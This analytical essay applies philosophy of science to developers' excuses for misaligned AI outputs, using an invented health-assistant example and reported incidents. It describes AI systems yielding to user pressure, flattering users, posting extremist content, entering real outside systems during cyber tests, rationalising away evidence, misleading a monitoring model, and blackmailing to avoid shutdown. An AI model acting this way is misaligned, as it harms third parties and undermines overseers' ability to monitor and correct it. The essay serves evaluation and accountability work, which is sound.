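A developer could name "confusion" in advance and then offer the 10 wrong answers as the only evidence that the assistant was confused. In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a condition that would exclude this. They wanted to show that laws with an "other things being equal" clause can have real content even if nobody can spell out the clause. Slightly simplified, their proposal is that "other things being equal, every *A* is a *B*" isn't empty if:

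- *A* and *B* are the kind of properties that can appear in scientific laws,
- whenever an *A* is not a *B*, some independent factor explains why, and
- the law helps to explain at least one actual case.

A factor is independent if it also explains something else that neither follows logically from the failure nor results from it. Pietroski and Rey compared an "other things being equal" clause to a cheque. Anyone who uses the clause promises to explain every exception, and if they can't, "the cheque was no good to begin with".

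The health assistant's developer could keep this promise by showing that long conversations also make the assistant forget things unrelated to medicines, such as an appointment date the user mentioned early on. If it remembers everything else perfectly after 20,000 words, calling the wrong answers "confusion" probably doesn't explain them.

Earman and Roberts found a serious flaw in Pietroski and Rey's condition, which is met even by the absurd law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A glass ball doesn't conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why and also explains some of its thermal properties. Every other exception has a similar explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz showed that "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" also meets the condition, because there is always some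 independent reason why no kangaroo was there.

By the same reasoning, we could say that, other things being equal, any assistant with a short name warns people about dangerous medicines. Whenever such an assistant fails to give a warning, something in its network explains both the failure and other outputs. A developer could therefore have a good explanation for every wrong answer without having shown that an aim to protect users explains the right ones.

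Earman and Roberts conclude that *A* has to be relevant to *B*, and they doubt that anyone can define relevance without circularity. They may be right, but we can test relevance without a general definition. Copper conducts electricity equally well as a cube or a ball, and glass equally badly, so being spherical makes no difference. Similarly, we could test the assistant by changing whatever is supposed to make it aligned and seeing whether it stops giving warnings. Pietroski and Rey's condition is still worth keeping, because an excuse with no independent evidence is no better than the undetectable influence on Uranus.

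### Removing the factor and adding it elsewhere

The conversations in which the health assistant went wrong were long, but they were also conversations in which the user wanted reassurance. To separate the two, testers can write four versions of the same conversation. All four involve the same two medicines and end with the same question. The testers make some versions long by adding harmless chat, and in some the user presses for reassurance, with the same number of pressing messages whether the conversation is short or long. They run each version 100 times and count the wrong answers (the counts are invented):

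| | Neutral user | User presses for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1 | 9 |
| Long conversation | 2 | 10 |

Making the conversation longer adds 1 wrong answer per 100, whether or not the user presses. Pressing adds 8, whether the conversation is short or long. The developer might suggest that length confuses the assistant only when it is also under pressure, but then the two together should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The extra damage is

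10 − 9 − 2 + 1 = 0

The errors are concentrated in the conversations with pressure, so conversation length doesn't excuse them. Suppose the developer had predicted that length alone raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. If that were true, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of seeing 2 or fewer wrong answers in the long neutral conversations, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing 9 or more in the short conversations with pressure. Length might still have a small effect. There were 12 wrong answers in the 200 long conversations and 10 in the 200 short ones. That gap could easily be chance, but these results don't rule out a true difference of a few percentage points.

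*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this design. Eight language models replied to posts by people thinking about suicide or self-harm. With each post, the models received a label for the post's topic, a response protocol written with clinicians, both, or neither. With neither, between 17.8% and 63.9% of each model's replies to Reddit posts had at least one fault, such as ignoring what the person had said.

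If the models had just failed to notice what the posts were about, the labels should have helped. The labels made the models more willing to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made them riskier. The protocol consistently made the replies safer. This counts against the excuse that the models didn't recognize the situation. It isn't decisive, because the labels for the Reddit posts named themes that a classifier had found, such as loneliness, and because another AI model scored the replies.

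In such experiments, changing one thing often changes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a new teaching method that works better than the old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Filler added to lengthen a conversation might also change its subject or tone. Testers can deal with this by using several kinds of filler, such as recipes, football results and travel plans. If they all have the same effect, length is the likely cause, but if only the recipes cause errors, the developer was wrong to blame length.

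### If the developer blames pressure

After seeing the table, the developer may say that pressure interferes with the assistant's aim to protect people. This is a new claim, because it implies that the assistant will be reliable in long conversations with calm users and unreliable in short ones with insistent users, the opposite of what the excuse of length implied. The developer got the idea from the table, so they can't use the table as evidence for it. The new claim needs its own test, perhaps with other medicines and different amounts of pressure.

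Suppose the excuse passes the test, and the wrong answers nearly disappear when users stop pressing and return when they start again. The critic, who holds that the assistant wants to please, predicted the same result. Protecting users and pleasing them conflict only under pressure, so the assistant's behavior under pressure also shows which it puts first.

Padding around a fragile glass is an interfering factor because the glass stays just as fragile. But bribes don't excuse a guard who lets in anyone who offers him money, because turning down bribes is part of being a good guard. Similarly, telling people things they don't want to hear is part of protecting them, so a disposition to yield to pressure may be the misalignment itself.

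Pressure could still cause innocent errors. An insistent user might say that a doctor has approved the combination, and an assistant that believed this would be making an honest mistake. Emotional messages might also distract the assistant from the medicines. To check for this, testers can have the user press just as hard for something harmless, such as a quick reply. If the assistant then makes as many errors, it is probably distracted, but if it makes them only when the user presses for the wrong answer, it is yielding.

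The assistant gave the warning in 91 of the 100 short conversations with pressure, so it doesn't do whatever users want. It may be disposed both to protect users and to please them, with the disposition to please sometimes being stronger. That would be a milder fault than wanting only to please, but still a fault in its aims.

### Evidence from inside the network

If testers ask the assistant whether it has noticed the danger, its answer is another output that the pressure might affect. Looking inside the network might show whether the assistant had recognized the danger before it answered.

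*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for something similar in three small chat models that refuse harmful requests. The researchers recorded each network's activity at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply, after the formatting markers that follow the request. Activity at the end of the request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity just before the reply mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still tended to reflect that the request was harmful.

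To test whether this activity had any effect, they calculated

harm pattern = average activity for harmful requests − average activity for harmless requests

and added the result to the network's activity while it read a harmless request. They made a refusal pattern in the same way from requests that the model had refused or accepted. In one model, adding the harm pattern made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal pattern made it refuse up to 100%.

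Both patterns caused refusals, so that result didn't show that they were different. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harm pattern tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal pattern generally left it at "No". This difference is good evidence that the two patterns have different functions.

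Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests. The models started to accept other harmful requests, but the activity that reflected harmfulness hardly changed. Two versions of a model can therefore recognize harm about equally well and act very differently, so finding that a system recognizes harm doesn't settle what it is disposed to do.

Later work partly supports the separation. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the cosine between the harm pattern and the change in activity that accompanies refusal stayed between -0.10 and 0.10. A cosine of 1 means two patterns point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes two cases where the network had clearly registered that a request was harmful, but changing a decision about a single later layer reversed whether the model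 refused. The same kind of change made no difference in 170 other comparisons, so such reversals may be unusual.

By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harm and refusal patterns were highly similar, at 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling for the measure. This could be partly an artefact, because if a model refuses nearly every harmful request, researchers calculate both patterns from nearly the same examples. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) identifies this problem in one model, where the cosine similarity was 0.98 at the end of the request but 0.49 while the model was reasoning.

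Reblitz-Richardson also tested what the decision to refuse depends on, by swapping parts of the network's activity between 42 pairs of matched requests in a model called OLMo-3. Swapping the part that carried moral information reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of the model's information about right and wrong. With so few pairs, though, a statistical test of the difference was inconclusive.

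The results also varied between models. In Llama 3.1, the corresponding figures were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal, so the two seemed to draw on much the same information. Reblitz-Richardson also found that adding a harm pattern to Llama 3.1 did not shift its judgments in the expected direction any more than adding a random pattern of the same strength did. Zhao and colleagues used an earlier Llama 3 model, so their causal result may not extend even to closely related models.

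This research is all about refusing harmful requests, while the health assistant has to warn someone who has asked an innocent question. Testers would first have to find activity that reflects the danger of the two medicines, then compare it across the four kinds of conversation. If it weakens when the user presses, the developer has some support for the claim that pressure interferes with recognizing danger. Testers could check this by copying the activity from a neutral conversation into one with pressure. If the warning came back, the loss of recognition probably caused the error.

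If the activity stays the same under pressure and the assistant still says the combination is safe, the excuse that it lost track of the danger fails. That wouldn't prove that its goal is to please the user, because something might have blocked the warning at a later stage. Testers would then need to find out what the decision to warn depends on. If it depends on signs of what the user wants to hear, and removing those signs from the network restores the warning, the critic has strong evidence that the goal is to please.

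Evidence from inside the network could also help with Earman and Roberts's objection. If the developer can identify the activity that is supposed to make the assistant protect people, testers can suppress it. If the assistant then gives just as many warnings, the activity was as irrelevant to them as a ball's shape is to whether the ball conducts electricity.

### A limit weighted by harm

An excuse can be true and the system can still be too dangerous to call aligned. The developer should therefore say in advance how much harm they would accept before giving up the claim. A simple error rate isn't enough, because some errors are much worse than others. One option is a score:

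harm score = sum over each kind of error of (errors per 10,000 conversations × weight)

Suppose that falsely calling a combination safe has a weight of 1 if the combination causes drowsiness and 100 if it can cause fatal bleeding, and that the limit is a score of 100 per 10,000 conversations. An assistant that makes 20 drowsiness errors in that many conversations scores 20 and stays within the limit, while one that makes 2 bleeding errors scores 200 and exceeds it.

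The limit also determines how much testing the developer must do. Even if the assistant makes no other errors, it is allowed at most 1 potentially fatal error per 10,000 conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, testers would need to see about 30,000 relevant conversations in a row without such an error.

A sincere but ignorant assistant could exceed any limit on harm, and its developer would then have to give up a true claim that it is aligned. Someone who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do will therefore object that a limit on harm confuses harm with bad aims. But giving up the claim only means that people shouldn't rely on it until somebody produces better evidence. The developer doesn't have to claim that the assistant is misaligned.

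How cautious they should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant is misaligned, and suppose that trusting a misaligned assistant would be 99 times as bad as distrusting an aligned one. The expected costs are equal when

99 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1%. Above that, it is better not to trust the assistant, even though it is probably aligned. People will disagree about the weights and the costs, and the developer has a reason to set the limit too high, so it would be better for someone else to set it.

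### Repairs that predict nothing new

When one excuse fails, the developer can always try another. After length and pressure, they might blame unusual wording, then the user's spelling, then the time of day. Each of these could be perfectly testable. But suppose that all of them are false, and that each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

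1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So we can't judge the last excuse without knowing how many came before it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge a whole series of theories in this way, not each theory separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his approach a radical revision of Popper's criterion for science. According to PhilPapers's *Imre Lakatos*, he divided a research programme into a hard core of laws, which its supporters don't give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise when predictions fail. These revisions are legitimate if they lead to new predictions and at least some of them come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it met this condition, and degenerating if its supporters kept revising the belt without this kind of success.

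The astronomers who proposed an unknown planet to explain the orbit of Uranus were revising the protective belt, and their programme was progressive because the planet turned out to exist. For the health assistant, the hard core is the claim that the assistant aims to protect its users, while length and pressure belong to the belt. Blaming pressure after the experiment is a degenerating move if it explains nothing beyond the four numbers in the table.

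Under Lakatos's test, the developer can keep investigating the assistant for as long as they like, provided that they don't call it aligned in the meantime based on an explanation they haven't found yet. The right explanation sometimes comes after many wrong ones, and a developer who had to stop after five failed repairs would never find a sixth that works.

New predictions can also come true without supporting the claim that the assistant is aligned. Suppose the developer says that the assistant yields to pressure because its training rewarded answers that users liked. This explanation predicts that the assistant will also agree with a wrong sum if the user insists, and that a version trained without users' ratings won't. If both predictions come true, the developer has learned something important about the assistant. But the critic could have made the same predictions, so they don't support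 the claim of alignment.

The developer needs a prediction that follows from an aim to protect users and not from an aim to please them. For example, if pressure only interferes with a protective aim, the assistant should correct itself once the pressure stops. Testers could have the user accept the false reassurance, thank the assistant and move on to planning a holiday. An assistant that aims to protect the user has a good reason to go back and warn that the medicines are dangerous, while one that aims to please has little reason to bring the subject up again.

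## How developers have explained misaligned outputs

The health assistant is invented, but several AI companies have had to publicly explain real misaligned outputs. We can judge their explanations by the same standards, asking whether the company named an interfering factor, had separate evidence for it and tested it. The wording also matters, because a company can explain how its system was able to do something without explaining why the system did it.

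### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and some of them got very strange replies. According to GeekWire, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose found his conversation so unsettling that he couldn't sleep. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that the problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. It tentatively suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the questions.

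Microsoft soon limited each conversation to 5 turns (a turn is a question and a reply) and each person to 50 turns a day. This was a sensible fix, since most people found what they wanted within 5 turns. But Microsoft couldn't tell from its effect whether the length of the conversations or provocation by users had caused the misaligned outputs, because the limit also gave users less time to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft could have separated the two causes by testing long, friendly conversations and short, hostile ones.

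The figure of 15 questions at least made the explanation specific. Microsoft later limited conversations to six turns and said it intended to raise the limit, which gave the company a chance to test the explanation. If conversation length caused the bad replies, they should have stayed rare until conversations neared 15 questions, however rude the user was.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and other extremist material on the social network X. In its apology, quoted by Wccftech, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" and called this cause "independent of the underlying language model". According to The Decoder (*Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*), the update had let an outdated instruction into Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions for how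 a model should behave. The outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

xAI named its factor precisely. It gave a starting time, about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and said that the update had been active for 16 hours. If Grok behaved well before and after those hours, the update probably did trigger the posts. But the word "independent" claims more than that. An instruction has an effect only through the model that reads it, and a different model might have refused to copy the tone of extremists. xAI could have checked by giving the same instruction to other models. Musk's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That sounds like a fault in the model's dispositions.

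A week later xAI described two more problems in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that it had no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to agree with the company. xAI didn't blame a faulty update this time, but it again changed the prompts. So changing a prompt can reduce a fault even when a bad prompt didn't cause it.

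It is also unclear whether xAI was defending the underlying model or all of Grok, including its instructions. People on X were dealing with the whole system, so Grok could have been misaligned even if the underlying model was sound.

### OpenAI blames its own training

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, making it noticeably more flattering. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

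OpenAI's explanation was that training had changed GPT-4o's dispositions. This was not a performance excuse, and is closer to what the critic says about the health assistant.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the changes. Each had looked beneficial individually, and reverting to the old version removed all of them at once. To test whether the ratings were responsible, OpenAI could have trained one version with all the changes except the ratings and another with only the ratings. If neither flattered people much, the combination would be the likely cause.

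OpenAI was frank about why it had missed the problem. Its behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and launched the update anyway. It later said this was "the wrong call". Users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to approve of flattery, so a flattering model and a helpful one would both have passed.

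According to Reuters, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing whether the model's aims or something else had caused this behavior.

### What a misconfigured test explains

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, in which its Claude models try to break into simulated computer systems. It found that in six of the runs a model had entered real systems, which belonged to three outside organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, a company called Irregular,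 the connection was open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

Meta gave a similar explanation on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that it was investigating (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" and pointed out that the testers had told the model to hack something (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026). Willison (2026) later noted that Google had confirmed similar incidents, also in a test that Irregular ran.

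The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and the false statement in the prompt partly explains why they attacked them. A soldier who is mistakenly given live ammunition for an exercise isn't to blame for the first shot. But if he sees somebody bleeding and keeps firing, the mistake no longer explains what he is doing. So the important question is what each model did when it saw evidence that its targets were real.

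Anthropic's first report showed that the three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack. The tests differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, as Anthropic said. Still, all three had an open connection, so that alone can't explain why one model stopped and the others didn't.

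There was also earlier evidence of a disposition to go too far. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on how the model did in tests, Anthropic said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Evidence from inside the network indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

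Anthropic changed its explanation twice. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it published a long assessment withdrawing its July judgement, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

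The July explanation implied that Mythos 5 would have behaved differently if it had doubted that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted the run many times from particular points, after editing what the model had just seen. When they added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its harmful plan, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still went outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the signs.

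When Mythos 5 was told bluntly that the system was live and on the public internet, it dropped its original plan every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. So the July explanation was partly right, because the model mostly avoided targets when it had no room to doubt they were real. But it did not stop when they were only probably real. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was a real company at 5%, which is a good reason to stop. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less without any new evidence.

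Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic took this as evidence of biased reasoning. That is probably right, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the copies did not see the earlier context. That context included the false statement that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted it would have some reason to read the evidence differently. It would also help to know how often the copies mistake evidence from a simulation for evidence of a real system.

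Another experiment suggests a new interfering factor. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how much it did before its next decision.

| Model's own turns after the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", which is a much better explanation than "confusion" because it specifies what interferes and how quickly. A disposition to forget limits after three turns is a serious fault even if the model respects them when reminded, because anyone who gives an agent a long task needs it to remember its limits while it works. This holds even if, as a defender of Mythos 5 could argue, the model is also disposed to respect limits and its own recent activity makes it forget them.

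Evidence from inside the network was weaker. The model explicitly described its surroundings as simulated during 234 actions. In 44 of these, one of Anthropic's tools translated the model's internal activity as a sign that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The assessment also relied heavily on AI models to classify outputs, and the edited runs kept the model's earlier actions, which may have made it more likely to continue them.

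Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, an AI model that checks records for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### A belief about permission, and a lucky stop

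Opus 4.7's behavior needed a different excuse, because when researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part.

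This explanation did better in tests. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real left the figure at about 67%, but a notice on the system denying permission cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. These results fit a model that wrongly thought it had permission, but they also fit one that never thought about permission and simply obeys prohibitions when it sees them. The second may be closer, since the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

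The research model's decision to stop deserves the same scrutiny. In July Anthropic had presented it as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. But when researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it would still be going after 100 actions would be

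0.945¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might in some runs never stop at all.

However, the set-up made stopping harder. In another experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its intended target was gone. This supports part of the original explanation, because a test without an option to stop encouraged the model to look for other targets.

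### When models say they are only being tested

Developers can also excuse harmful acts in experiments by saying that the model knew the story was made up and was playing its role. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this explanation directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In their scenario, an AI system managing a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test before acting, and sorted its runs by what it concluded.

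| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| The situation was real | 55.1% |
| It was a test | 6.5% |

If the model had blackmailed people only as part of a game, it should have done so at least as often when its output called the scenario a test. It did so less often, which counts against that excuse for this model and this scenario. The result doesn't show what the model would do in real life, because the scenario was artificial and made blackmail unusually convenient. The researchers also didn't control which runs the model labeled as real, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both the label and whether it blackmailed.

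Anthropic's newer experiments seem to support the excuse that the 2025 study undermined. Researchers built a simulated version of the misconfigured test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model stated that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was in fact a simulation. But the editing experiments on Mythos 5 give a reason for caution. If a model inclined to finish a task tends to conclude that nothing is real, harm and talk of simulation will occur together even though the talk doesn't cause the harm.

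A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Its statements aren't enough to tell which. The Mythos 5 system card reports that the model was aware of being tested at significant rates, but did not always say so. Researchers who sort runs by what the model states will therefore misclassify some runs where it suspected a test without saying so. Editing the situation avoids this problem, as long as the edits actually change what the model believes.

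The large differences between models also limit how much the test set-up can explain. Every model faced the same kind of impossible task, with an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour. That may have made every model behave worse, but it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 did serious harm more than twice as often as its successor.

### Risk ratings and outside checks

Companies also sum up their judgement of a model in a rating. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). METR added that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident shows that a lack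 of known incidents can be weaker evidence than it seems, though it doesn't refute METR's judgement, because that version was unfinished and ran without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in the Opus 5 system card to "low" in the Opus 5.5 card, which it released about two weeks after the September assessment. The timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused the change. Outsiders could learn more from such ratings if developers said in advance which findings would raise them.

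Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning, but only as far as their access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They say Anthropic's feedback led them to make minor changes but not to redact anything or change their conclusions. For the incidents themselves, a separate agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

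### A good diagnosis doesn't remove responsibility

Anthropic traced the misaligned outputs to one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. It released the version trained without these tasks because staff preferred using it and its slightly worse alignment results were within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic later took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

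This is better evidence than OpenAI offered about GPT-4o, because both versions came from the same starting point. It also makes the developer look more to blame, because if training made Mythos 5 reckless, Anthropic controlled the cause of its behaviour. The same is true of a misconfigured test, whether Anthropic or its partner made the mistake.

The law can hold a company responsible without deciding what its system was trying to do. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use.

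The directive would not have helped the organizations whose systems the models entered in 2026, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. Other laws may apply. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, thinks prosecutors would have to open an investigation if a victim filed a criminal complaint.

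Suppose a health assistant goes on sale in Europe in 2027, and someone suffers internal bleeding after it wrongly says that two medicines are safe together. The injured person would normally have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although a court can presume the defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The developer might prove that the assistant aimed to protect its users and that pressure from users interfered. The assistant would still not be safe enough, because a developer can expect worried people to press for reassurance.

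The developer could still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence generally protects a company from liability, though member states can restrict it. A developer who had run the experiment on length and pressure before selling the assistant could hardly use it, because that experiment would have revealed the defect.
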